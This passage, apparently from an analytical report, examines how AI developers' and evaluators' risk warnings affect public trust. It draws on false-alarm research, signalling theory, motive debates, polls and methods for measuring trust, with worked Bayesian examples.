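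The students whose forecasts included the chance of frost were in a position more like Omar's. They could see that salting on a night with a 25% chance of frost would usually be unnecessary but was still worth doing.

### The 2009 influenza pandemic

A single warning from a global body about a danger most people have never experienced may be a better match for AI than tornado warnings, which come several times a year. On 11 June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of a new influenza virus, H1N1, and governments bought vaccine on a large scale. The virus spread around the world, as the WHO had warned, and killed many thousands of people, but most of those infected had a milder illness than officials had feared.

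In *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions Relative to the 2009 H1N1 Pandemic in Switzerland* (2012), Bangerter, Krings and colleagues asked the same 602 people twice how much they trusted various institutions, including medical organisations, the WHO, the Swiss government, the drug industry and the media. Trust in almost all of them fell between the first survey in spring 2009, as the outbreak began, and the second in spring 2010.

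Because the same people answered twice, a change in who responded cannot explain the fall in trust. But there was no comparison group that had lived through a severe pandemic, or through no pandemic at all. Trust may have been unusually high at the start, when people were looking to the authorities for help, and many respondents worried about the vaccine's side effects. Trust also fell so generally that it is hard to blame a warning that only some of these institutions had given. Most importantly for the cry-wolf effect, the survey could not show whether people would believe the next warning. Respondents said they had followed the official recommendations, so compliance in 2009 did not collapse even as trust declined.

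### Do the findings carry over to AI?

In weather research, people receive the same kind of warning many times and soon learn how it turned out. LeClerc's students got 60 results in one sitting. Most research on risk has a gap that is serious for AI. As Eiser, Bostrom and colleagues (2012) point out in *Risk interpretation and action*, it deals with single individuals facing a single threat at one point in time, whereas in real life people influence one another.

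People can easily dismiss a warning about AI as a false alarm too soon, because harm from a model may take years to appear, whereas a tornado warning expires within the hour. Suppose Ruth thinks a warning is 80% likely to be right and that, if it is, there is a 20% chance of visible harm within a year. A year without visible harm should lower her confidence in the warning only to 76%, but if she dismisses it as a false alarm, she lowers her confidence to zero.

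Ruth may also blame the whole industry for each developer's error. Suppose five developers each raise one false alarm. If she keeps a separate tally for each, starting from her Beta(8, 2) prior, she expects 73% of each developer's warnings to be true. If she keeps a single tally for "the AI companies", starting from the same prior, she expects 53%. Real observers would probably fall between these figures, as Eiser and White's experiment with doctors suggests. A careful developer could then lose credibility because of a careless competitor's false alarms, and would have less reason to be careful.

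The weather service has an official rule for deciding whether a warning came true, but there is no such rule for AI warnings. Given five AI warnings, Ruth might count all of them as false and get 53%, while a biosecurity specialist might decide that two came true, leave three undecided and get 83%, even though both did the arithmetic correctly. This is less of a problem for tornado warnings because people soon forget the false ones, and the weather service does not tell the public about them. Critics of AI developers do remind people of past warnings, so the public may notice false alarms about AI more than those about tornadoes.

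AI warnings also differ from weather warnings in what people can do about them. Someone who hears a tornado warning can go down to the basement, but she can do little by herself about an AI model that might help a terrorist. She can support a law or vote for a candidate. How governments respond therefore matters more than how households do, and the weather studies did not examine governments.

### Have AI warnings used up their credibility?

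Critics often say that AI developers and safety researchers warned too early and too often, so nobody will listen when the danger is real. They usually cite GPT-2 first. They think credibility is limited and that warnings about weak models used it up. The worldspiritsockpuppet post raises the concern that some people accept the same premise and keep quiet about real risks to save their one warning.

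The learning example gives the critics some support, because it shows that credibility can be slow to recover even if people are perfectly fair-minded. After five false alarms, Ruth expects 53% of warnings to be true, and one correct warning raises this only to 56%. She would need 20 correct warnings in a row to return to 80%.

Those who defend early warnings can reply that many of the supposed false alarms were early or precautionary, not false, and that people should expect a run of false alarms when the danger is rare. Missed events reduce trust too, so staying silent is also a risk.

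The reply is a strong defence of giving warnings but a weaker prediction of how the public will react. Omar kept his trust because somebody had told him in advance to expect nine false alarms in ten. Developers have mostly not given the public a figure like that, and saying "we cannot rule it out" does not provide one. Someone who took each warning as a forecast of disaster has some reason to feel misled, even if the caveats were accurate.

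Neither side has much data. The critics mainly cite warnings that look foolish in hindsight, which does not show that anyone stopped believing later ones. Low trust in AI companies does not show this either, because in the 2023 survey by Bullock and colleagues, people who distrusted the companies also tended to believe in the danger. Most Americans still called AI bad for society in October 2026, more than seven years after the GPT-2 announcement. This suggests that the public has not dismissed every warning, but people can think AI is bad for society because of jobs or data centres, without considering catastrophe.

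Evidence from other hazards suggests that repeated false alarms are more likely to erode trust gradually than to destroy it. The risk is probably greatest among journalists, officials and others who follow AI closely enough to remember earlier warnings, and whose response to the next warning will also matter most.

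## Developers, evaluators and the question of motive

A developer that calls its own product dangerous could be confessing a fault, advertising the product's power, or asking for rules that would hurt its rivals. Eiser and White expect the public to suspect that a company which profits from a risky product is biased against caution. A company that stresses its product's dangers doesn't fit that suspicion, so people need another explanation for its warnings, and their trust should depend on which one they choose.

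The accusations against developers come mostly from opinion pieces and rivals. The psychological evidence comes from experiments on courts, politics and corporate crises. Only one poll discussed here included a direct question about why AI leaders issue warnings. The probabilities in the worked examples are invented.

### The marketing and lobbying charges

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model was too good at finding security flaws in software. It gave access to a small group of organisations instead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this fear-based marketing. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* reports that he compared Anthropic to someone who has built a bomb, is about to drop it on you, and offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million. He added that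 some people have long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and that fear is probably the best way to justify that.

Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, makes a broader version of the argument. AI companies need huge sums from investors who expect to be buying into the most powerful technology in history, and warning that AI could end civilisation makes it sound that powerful. Serazio, a professor of communication, thinks a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement, whether or not anybody intended it to. He does not accuse anyone of lying. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) says that talk of danger helps with fundraising, because it suggests that only a few companies can build AI safely, but that it also frightens consumers.

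Some critics accuse developers of exaggerating danger to obtain rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Mistral, a French developer, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using recent safety incidents to promote rules that would stifle competition, according to Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*. The advocacy group Public Citizen complains in *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It* that after years of warnings the companies turned to heavy lobbying and set up phony coalitions. But lobbying budgets alone don't show why companies issued the warnings, because a company can spend the same money to get strict rules or to avoid them.

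Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives the fullest reply. He rejects both charges, along with a third, that companies talk about extinction to distract people from present harms. He has three arguments:

- Experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad.
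- The companies' leaders were worried before they had companies. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, debated the risk from superintelligence in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he did not work in technology.
- As corporate plots, these would be incredibly stupid.

The agreement of outside experts is good evidence that companies did not invent the danger. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports similar findings from a more recent survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. But these surveys cannot rule out that companies have commercial reasons for choosing when and how forcefully to warn about a real danger.

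Amodei's early record is better evidence of sincerity, because in 2013 he had nothing to sell. But it is evidence only about him, and others in a company may have different motives. Alexander quotes a New Yorker story about Page Hedley, a lawyer Amodei hired in 2017 while working at OpenAI. Hedley proposed that AI laboratories form a coalition to avoid a catastrophic arms race. He recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money. If two such people later approve the same warning, one may do so out of fear and the other to please investors, in which case the company has no single motive for issuing it.

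Alexander's third argument is the weakest, at least as a reply to the marketing charge, because a company considering a share sale might accept some unpopularity among consumers if it impressed investors. Serazio notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering share sales that could value them at a trillion dollars. Scaring the public still looks like a bad way to sell a chatbot. In an NBC News poll that Axios cites, only 26% of voters viewed AI positively.

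The critics have interests too. Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, and Punto Informatico's *Sam Altman accusa Anthropic* notes that he has spoken repeatedly of existential risk and signed statements about human extinction. Five months after his remark about the bomb, he supported Amodei's call to slow down AI. Mistral would have to obey the rules it objects to. Alexander observes that Yann LeCun, one of the best-known scientists who say they are not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Anyone who discounts Anthropic's warnings because Anthropic profits from them should discount the critics' reassurances for the same reason.

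### Experiments on speakers who argue against their own interest

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people find a speaker more convincing when he argues against his own interests. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams published the classic demonstration in 1966. They gave participants a newspaper interview in which either a career criminal or a respected public official argued for stricter or more lenient courts. When the criminal argued for leniency, he moved opinion slightly the other way. When he argued for stricter courts, he was about as persuasive as the official.

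Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) investigated why this happens. Their participants read a politician's speech attacking a company for pollution. Some believed he had a business background or was addressing the company's supporters. Others believed he was an environmentalist or was addressing environmentalists. The speech was more persuasive to people who had expected him to take the company's side.

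Eagly and colleagues distinguished two suspicions that listeners may have about a speaker. Listeners may suspect knowledge bias, where the speaker has a distorted view of the facts, perhaps because of his background, or reporting bias, where he sees the facts clearly but tells his audience what suits him. A surprising message weakens whichever suspicion the listener had.

People who call the warnings marketing are accusing developers of reporting bias, and most replies address only that accusation. But a developer's staff could be honest and still have knowledge bias. People who feared AI in 2013 were more likely than others to join a company founded on that fear, so the staff's alarm in 2026 partly reflects who applied to work there. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end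 of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt." Alexander estimates that resigning probably cost Coxon millions of dollars in shares, which makes reporting bias very unlikely in his case but doesn't settle whether he and his colleagues are right.

A more serious obstacle to applying these experiments to AI is that people disagree about what is good for an AI developer. Walster and colleagues' participants could tell at once that the criminal was arguing against his interest, because everyone knows that criminals prefer lenient courts. Someone who thinks that fear drives away customers will trust a developer more for issuing a warning, while someone who thinks that fear attracts investors will see the warning as self-promotion and trust the developer less. The two could differ in this way even if they agreed about everything the warning said and about how far to trust a person who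 speaks against his interest.

A competitor's concessions may therefore be more informative than a developer's claims about itself. In the interview where he mocked Anthropic, Altman also said that some safety concerns would be legitimate and that there would be very dangerous models that companies would have to release differently. That admission weakened his own attack, so by the logic of these experiments it deserves more weight than his other remarks.

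### Disclosing bad news before others do

Lawyers sometimes reveal the worst fact about their own client before the other side can, a tactic known as stealing thunder. Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle tested it on mock jurors in 1993 and found that damaging evidence hurt a party less when its own lawyer mentioned it first than when its opponent revealed it. Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen similarly found in 2005 that people rated a company in a crisis as more credible when it announced the problem itself.

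In these experiments the bad news always came out, and only the source varied. Like the nuclear plant experiment, they therefore cannot show whether a company would have done better to keep a secret that nobody else would have revealed.

The tactic can also fail when someone points out the motive behind it. In a 2003 study by Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Kipling Williams, the benefit disappeared when the opposing lawyer told mock jurors that the other side had revealed the evidence first to soften its effect. Critics who call AI warnings a marketing trick are making a similar accusation. If people respond as the jurors did, even a false accusation could cancel the credit a developer would otherwise earn for frankness. Nobody has run this experiment with AI warnings, and jurors who must reach a verdict pay closer attention than most people who read the news.

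### Working out what a warning reveals about sincerity

Economists have a more precise way to treat motive. In 1973 Michael Spence argued that employers can learn something from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that less able people would find it too hard to get one. Similarly, a costly signal from an organisation is an act that an insincere organisation would find too expensive to imitate. An observer learns nothing from an expensive act if it costs sincere and insincere organisations the same amount and benefits them equally.

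Suppose Ruth, the survey respondent, thinks a developer is equally likely to be sincere or insincere about danger. She believes that 90% of sincere developers would make a public statement like the one she has just read, and so would 60% of insincere ones. Bayes' rule multiplies her odds of 1 to 1 by 90/60, which gives 1.5 to 1, or a 60% probability that the developer is sincere. Now suppose that, instead of reading the statement, she had learned of an act that 90% of sincere developers would perform but only 10% of insincere ones would. Her odds would be 9 to 1, or a 90% probability that the developer is sincere.

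The statement changes her estimate very little because insincere developers make such statements too. If she had started with only a 20% probability that the developer was sincere, the statement would have raised it to 27% and the costly act to 69%. A developer with a poor reputation could therefore still repair it through costly acts, but hardly through statements alone.

Developers' actual behaviour varies a lot in what it costs them and what an insincere developer could gain by copying it.

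| Act | Cost to the developer | What an insincere developer could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Almost nothing | Attention and a reputation for powerful products |
| Stricter safeguards on a released model | Engineering work and some annoyed users | A reputation for care, while sales continue |
| Withheld release | Sales to the general public while it lasts | Publicity and contracts with selected customers |
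| Paused training | Time lost to competitors | Little, unless it needed the pause for other reasons |

Employees can give up more than their employers can to show that they mean a warning. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and, as Alexander recounts, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Such a sacrifice is strong evidence that the person is sincere. It doesn't help the former employer, though, because an employee who gives up that much money to leave is also telling the public not to trust the company.

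### Does withholding a model also sell it?

Altman's joke about the bomb shelter is an argument about whether keeping Mythos Preview from the public was a costly signal of sincerity. If the restriction made the model more desirable to large companies, Anthropic gave up less than it seemed to, and an insincere developer might have done the same. The organisations with access included Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase, which most companies would want as customers. Punto Informatico describes the charge against Anthropic as using the model's danger to sell an exclusive, premium product.

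If 45% of insincere developers in the worked example would withhold a model for the publicity, instead of 10%, Ruth's probability that the developer is sincere would rise from 50% to 67%, instead of 90%. If withholding were so profitable that 90% of both sincere and insincere developers did it, her probability would stay at 50%.

The dispute is largely about money, and outsiders lack the figures to settle it. They would need to know what Anthropic would have earned from an immediate public release and how much business the limited one brought in. Anthropic did later release a version of the model, so it delayed some sales rather than giving them all up. OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 cost it even less, because in 2019 it had no product for sale that depended on the model. That decision is therefore a poor example of a costly signal, whatever one thinks of the warning.

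Pausing training is harder to use as marketing, because there is no model to sell to selected customers. Critics often object that developers would stop if they really believed their warnings. This objection is strong if nearly all sincere developers would stop. Suppose 90% of sincere developers would pause, but only 10% of insincere ones. If a developer initially has a 50% probability of being sincere, that probability falls to 10% when it issues a warning and continues training.

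A developer that sincerely believes its warnings might keep building AI because it expects less careful competitors to overtake it if it stops alone. In 2017 Amodei told an interviewer that he feared a race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped they could be made to cooperate. If just 20% of sincere developers would pause alone, a developer's failure to pause lowers the probability that it is sincere only from 50% to 47%. Continuing to build is therefore weak evidence that a developer is lying, though it may still be a good reason not to trust it.

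An executive who calls for all AI developers to slow down is offering to accept a loss only if competitors accept it too. If the executive expects them to refuse, making the offer carries little risk.

### What the public makes of developers' motives

The polling firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September 2026 why AI leaders warn that the technology could kill humanity. About half thought the leaders genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

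That leaves roughly a quarter of Americans who chose neither answer. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) reports only the 26% who call the warnings marketing, describes them as a loud minority and concludes that the public by and large believes what AI leaders are telling it. But people who do not call the warnings marketing may be unsure, or may suspect a different motive such as lobbying. More accurately, people who think the warnings are sincere outnumber those who think they are marketing by about two to one, and many people have not taken a side.

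The result in France was almost the same. Public First asked 2,094 French adults, and Clubic reports that 49.2% thought the warnings sincere, 25.4% thought them a marketing ploy, and the remaining 25.4% gave neither answer. Among people aged 25 to 34, 34.2% suspected marketing. Clubic reports that the question was about employees of AI laboratories, whereas The Express Tribune reports that it was about AI leaders. The difference could matter, because employees usually have less to gain from advertising than chief executives do, and people may judge them differently.

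The timing of the survey probably helped the warners. Coxon had resigned on 8 September, giving up a fortune, and Amodei had published his call for a slowdown just before the interviews began. Some people had therefore recently heard about Coxon's resignation when they were asked about sincerity. However, President Trump called the risk of extinction a hoax on 14 September, in the middle of the survey.

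The answer options, as both outlets report them, also treat sincere belief and marketing as alternatives, so none fits someone who agrees with Serazio that a warning can be both. Someone who thinks the warnings are sincere may still distrust the people who give them. In the same poll, 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% wanted to pause development, 31% wanted to continue and 22% did not know. Some of those who wanted a pause must have believed that the executives were sincere and wanted someone to stop them.

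Landymore treats the 48% as further proof that the public accepts what AI leaders tell it, but it is poor proof. People can want a pause because they fear for their jobs, or because they think the companies are liars who should not be in charge of anything. The published results do not compare trust among people who gave each answer, which would be an easy way to examine the link between perceived sincerity and trust.

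### Who pays the evaluators and who lets them in

If people cannot tell what a developer's motives are, they can look for someone else who has checked its claims. An evaluator is useful only if its findings do not depend on the developer, but it may rely on the developer for money, access or the evidence itself.

The main evaluators have different sources of funding. Donations fund METR, which takes no payment from developers for its evaluations but accepts free use of their models. The British government funds the AI Security Institute. Irregular, which tested OpenAI's Astra, is a private company that works for developers, so it has an obvious reason to keep them happy. The other two are under less pressure to please developers, but they have interests of their own, since donors and ministers would have little reason to fund them if AI turned out to be harmless.

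All three need the developer's permission to test a model before its release. The developer decides when they may start, how long they have and which version they see, and an evaluator that embarrasses a company could find it harder to get access to the next model. This pressure could favour reassuring reports if the developer is eager to release the model, or frightening ones if it wants to advertise the model's power, as the critics allege.

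Polls suggest that the public would welcome outside checks, but they give only indirect clues about how far it would trust the people who carry them out. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Very few trust the companies to do the job alone: in a poll by the campaign group Demand Progress, which Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* describes, 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted them to give safety adequate priority. (Campaign groups choose their questions with a result in mind, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

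Government is an imperfect alternative. Most Americans want federal officials to play a major part in setting AI safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, but AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that fewer than half trust information from government agencies. Scientists are more widely trusted. In an October 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 76% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in them to act in the public's interest. Eiser and White's British respondents also rated scientists well above government and business.

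The UK institute employs scientists and is part of a government, so people could trust or distrust it depending on which of these they have in mind. None of the polls asked about a named evaluator. If people judge evaluators by their role, as Eiser and White's account of trust suggests, an institute might gain more trust by presenting its findings as the work of its researchers than by having a minister announce them.

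### Claude Mythos Preview as a case of outside corroboration

Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview was at first hard to check. The company claimed that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It could not publish most of them until the software was fixed, so outsiders had to take its word. *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026), on the blog On my Om, argues that the company wanted to be taken at its word. It says the name encourages people to accept a story without demanding evidence, and it calls Anthropic's confessional tone "authority posing as confessional cosplay". A name is weak evidence of intent, but the complaint that a confession is no substitute for a test could fairly be made about any developer.

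The UK AI Security Institute tested the model that same month and published its own results. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. The institute cautioned that the network had no active defenders, so it could not say whether the model could break into a well-defended one.

These results support part of what Anthropic claimed. The institute designed and ran the test, so the score was not a product of Anthropic's marketing. But breaking into a weakly defended network is a different skill from finding unknown flaws in the world's main operating systems, so the results confirm only in a general way that the model was unusually good at cyberattacks. The test also did not show that Anthropic was right to withhold the model. That depends on how much harm attackers would have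 done with it and how much good defenders would have done.

The results did make Anthropic's motives matter less in judging the danger. A warning can promote a product and still be accurate, and once an outsider has measured what a model can do, people who see the warning as a sales pitch and people who see it as a confession have the same evidence about the danger. They may still disagree about the company, and someone who resented the sales pitch is unlikely to resent it less after learning that the model really is dangerous.

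### Why independence matters so much

Suppose Ruth thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. The developer then warns about it. She thinks the developer is three times as likely to warn about a dangerous model as a harmless one, and that many warnings about harmless models are marketing. The warning raises her odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

Next, an evaluator reports that it has also found the danger. If it ran its own test, and that test is five times as likely to give this result for a dangerous model as for a harmless one, Ruth's probability rises from 25% to about 63% (odds of 15 to 9). If the evaluator only repeated the conclusion of the developer's report, it would have announced the danger whether or not the model was dangerous, so Ruth should stay at 25%, however distinguished the evaluator is.

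Often she will not know which of these has happened. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the evaluator just repeated the developer. Suppose also that the test reports danger for 75% of dangerous models and 15% of harmless ones, which keeps the ratio of five. An evaluator that might be repeating the developer would then report danger 87.5% of the time if the model is dangerous and 57.5% of the time if it is harmless. The report is only about one and a half times as likely if the model is dangerous, so it raises her probability to 34%. Doubt about the evaluator's independence has removed about three-quarters of the increase, even though the test is as accurate as before.

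An evaluator that contradicted the developer would not raise this doubt, because it could not have been copying. If its test found no danger, Ruth's probability would fall from 25% to about 9%. An evaluator that has sometimes disagreed with developers in public is therefore more believable when it agrees with them. If an evaluator has never disagreed, Ruth can't tell whether it defers to developers or has only assessed developers who happened to be right.

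Evaluators can remove much of this doubt by publishing who paid for the work, which version of the model they tested, who designed the test and whether the developer could block or edit the report. Agreement among several evaluators is weaker evidence if they all used the same test, because a flaw in the test would mislead all of them. Similarly, newspapers that report the same press release would all repeat any error in it, and most people will have first heard the warning through such reports.

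## How the effect on trust is measured

Two researchers can study the same warning and disagree about how it affected trust, because one asks people whether they trust the developer and the other observes whether they follow its advice. Many methods can show that trust changed after a warning, but showing that the warning caused the change usually requires an experiment.

The evidence here comes from surveys and experiments on AI and from one experiment on advice about other dangers. None of the AI studies tested a warning from a developer or evaluator. The sample-size calculations use standard formulas.

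### One question or several

The cheapest method is to ask people directly. In their 2023 survey, Bullock and colleagues told people that AI systems have many parts and asked how far they trusted some of them, including "companies". They answered on a sliding scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much), and the average was 3.42. The survey also asked whether people trusted the creators of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to "put safety over profits". The researchers scored the possible answers of no, not sure and yes as 1, 4 and 7, and the average was 3.19.

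Those averages are close, but the questions measure different things. The general question doesn't specify what people are trusting companies to do, so one person may think of privacy and another of whether the chatbot gets its facts right. The profits question is about motive. Ruth, the survey respondent from earlier, might give the companies a 5 for making things that work and still answer "no" about profits. If a developer gave up sales to keep a dangerous model off the market, her answer about profits would be more likely to change than her general rating. A poll that asked only the general question could miss the change.

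The scoring also treats people without an opinion as moderately trusting, because "not sure" counts as 4. The published average and standard deviation imply that about 49% of people answered "no" to the profits question, 29% "not sure" and 22% "yes". If a warning moved a tenth of the public from "no" to "not sure", the average would rise by 0.3 points, even though nobody had come to trust the companies.

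Researchers often average several questions to reduce the noise in any one of them. Bullock and colleagues combined the two questions above with a third, which asked whether people trusted the creators of an AI to "control all current and future versions" of it. Answers to the three were fairly closely correlated, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.76 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. But an average can hide changes in opposite directions. If a warning convinced people that a developer was honest but also that it was losing control, the combined score might not change.

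The choice of questions can change a study's findings. When Bullock and colleagues measured trust in governments with a single question, they found that people with more trust were less keen on slowing AI down (a correlation of −0.28). When they averaged the answers with those to two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, the correlation nearly vanished (−0.05).

Studies of warnings would do better to ask several questions and report the answers separately. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues used a scale with five parts: credibility, prudence, unbiasedness, self-correction and benefit. They found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. Nobody seems to have used the scale on AI warnings, but it would suit them well. A precautionary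 rating might raise a developer's score for prudence, while a false alarm that the developer openly withdrew might raise its score for self-correction but lower its score for credibility.

Pollsters can also ask whom people trust to do a particular job. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll for the campaign group Future of Life Institute, asked people whom they trust for guidance on AI safety. This question is about who will tell the truth about the danger, not who will keep it in check.

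### Polls before and after a warning

A single poll measures only baseline trust. To estimate marginal trust, pollsters need at least two polls and need to know how much their results can differ by chance.

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people whether they trust a developer, and asks 1,000 different people after the developer has issued a warning. If true support stays at 40%, the standard error of the difference between the polls is

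√(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

Chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 4.3 points (1.96 standard errors) only one time in 20. A rise from 40% to 43% is therefore weak evidence that trust changed, while a rise to 45% is fairly good evidence. Newspapers usually print the margin of error for a single poll, which here is 3 points, so readers who compare a change with that margin will too often conclude that trust has changed. If trust rose by 4.3 points, two polls of this size would show a statistically significant rise only about half the time.

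Real polls are less precise than this, because pollsters weight the answers to make their sample resemble the population. If weighting increases the variance by half, the polls must differ by 5.3 points. Bryson Gillette reported a margin of error of 2.2 points for 2,000 interviews, which is what the formula gives for a simple random sample. The firm weighted its sample, but this margin doesn't account for that.

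A change in trust that is too large to be chance may still have a cause other than the warning. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) compared American views of AI with those in its 2022 report and found similar trends. But OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and many warnings followed, so a comparison over that period cannot isolate the effect of any one event. Polls taken closer together leave fewer other possible causes, but a warning often coincides with a product launch, a resignation or an argument with the government.

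One remedy is to ask also about trust in a competitor that gave no warning. If trust in the developer that warned rises by 5 points and trust in the competitor rises by 4, most of the rise probably has some other cause. This comparison can mislead if the warning also affects trust in the competitor. In Eiser and White's experiment, for example, one doctor's error slightly lowered trust in other doctors. If the warning caused both rises, subtracting one from the other would hide most of its effect.

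### Interviewing the same people again

In a panel, researchers question the same people before and after an event, as in the Swiss study of the 2009 influenza pandemic. A panel is more precise than two separate polls because much of the random variation in who answers cancels out. If people's answers in the two rounds correlate at 0.6, a change of about 2.7 points would be as convincing as a 4.3-point change between separate samples.

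A panel also shows who changed their minds. Trust could stay at 40% while 15% of people lost trust in the developer and another 15% gained it. Two ordinary polls would suggest the warning had no effect. The experiment on police shootings gives some reason to expect a split like this.

People drop out of panels, though, and those who stay may be more interested in the subject. Repeated questions about AI companies may also make members follow news they would otherwise have ignored. Researchers also cannot use a panel to establish what caused a change in trust if every member lived through the same events. They could compare members who heard the warning with members who did not, but people who follow AI news differ from people who don't in many other ways.

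Surveys repeated over several years can at least test whether people warm to AI as they get used to it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which took part in the research on AI scientists, reports that views of these scientists did not significantly improve from 2024 to 2025, even as AI became more common in everyday life. If trust in a developer rose after a warning during that period, growing familiarity with AI would be a less likely explanation. However, views may have changed by too little for the survey to detect.

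### Imagined events

Experimenters avoid most of these problems by deciding at random who learns what. With imaginary events they can also choose the outcome, which nobody can do with a real warning. So most of what researchers know about trust after false alarms comes from experiments that use made-up stories, such as ones about fictitious nuclear plants.

Researchers can run such an experiment in two ways. They can ask each participant about a series of events, as Eiser and White did. This requires few people, but participants have to predict their own reactions, and reading the events side by side makes the differences between them easy to notice. Researchers can also give each participant only one event, ask how much they now trust the organisation, and compare the groups that read different events. This avoids asking participants for predictions but requires far more people.

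*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) comes closest to an experiment of this kind on AI developers. In February 2024, the researchers recruited 600 people in Singapore through Telegram groups. Each person graded 40 unnamed AI companies, the first 13 as practice. The descriptions varied five features: concern for society, outside standards, training data, the range of situations the technology could handle, and how fully the company explained its technology.

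A company that fully explained how its technology worked got a grade 1.82 points higher than one that explained nothing, and selective explanations raised the grade by 0.87. A company that had thought about its technology's benefits for society and listened to customers got 1.52 points more than one that did neither. Performance had little effect. Technology that could handle many complex situations earned only 0.14 points more than technology limited to standard ones. By these estimates, a company with the worst level of every feature would get a grade of about 2.9 and one with the best would get 7.0, so full explanations alone account for over two-fifths of the difference.

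This experiment did measure trust in the organisation that was communicating. But the companies explained how their products worked without admitting that they were dangerous, and participants never learned how anything turned out. The description of the caring company also mentioned only the benefits of its technology. If participants trusted it more because it sounded optimistic, a developer that talks about catastrophe might not gain the same trust. Participants also had to take the descriptions as true, whereas Ruth can doubt a real company that calls itself transparent.

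### Real messages

Researchers can instead randomly assign people to read different real articles or statements, then question them. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, did this with 1,491 American adults in March and April 2024. About half read three short passages about AI, which covered language models, a program that detects cervical cancer, and chatbots as romantic partners. The others read about scientific advances that did not involve AI: how babies learn language, a treatment for ovarian cancer, and the brain chemistry of love. After each passage, people rated the statement "I trust this innovation/advance based on the information provided" from 1 to 5.

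Trust was lower for the AI passages in all three areas, by 0.75 standard deviations for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for relationships. But the passages differed in more than whether they mentioned AI. In relationships, one passage described a finding about brain chemistry and the other described a romantic chatbot, a product many people find unpleasant, so part of that gap may reflect what people think of artificial girlfriends. The experiment also had no group that read nothing, so it cannot show whether news about AI lowered trust from its earlier level.

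People also rated how afraid each passage made them. Nikolova and Angrisani estimate that fear explained about 16% of the gap for language, 10% for relationships and 7% for medicine. If that holds for warnings, people may distrust a technology for many reasons besides fear. The experiment measured trust in the innovation, not in the company that made it or the website that described it.

In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) varied whether the message stressed risk or progress, which is closer to varying whether somebody warns. In one online experiment, 862 people in Germany read a news-style article about AI. Those whose article stressed progress trusted AI more, and machine-like wording raised trust further. In a second experiment, 868 people got their information by talking to a chatbot, and the emphasis on risk or progress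 affected their opinions only indirectly.

The article experiment measured trust in AI, not in the writer or publisher. A successful warning about AI's risks should lower trust in AI, and a reader could trust AI less because she trusts the person who warned her. In the chatbot experiment, people evaluated the speaker, but it was a machine, not an organisation with a reputation to lose.

*Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors* (2025), an experiment published in the journal *Science Communication*, measured trust in the speaker. American adults read a first-person account in which a medical scientist described the values that led them to develop AI. The speaker was an individual explaining good intentions, so the result may not apply to a company announcing a danger.

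Another problem with testing real AI warnings is that many participants will already have heard them. If 40% have made up their minds about a warning before the experiment, reading it can change the views of only the other 60%, so the experiment will underestimate the warning's effect by 40%. Researchers can reduce this error by testing a warning on the day it appears.

### How many people an experiment needs

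An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is small but worth knowing about. It would equal 0.17 points on the seven-point scale of the general question by Bullock and colleagues. In a poll, it would roughly correspond to a rise from 40% to 44% in the share of people who trust the developer.

The usual aim is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, while accepting a 5% risk of a false positive. For a comparison of two groups, the formula is

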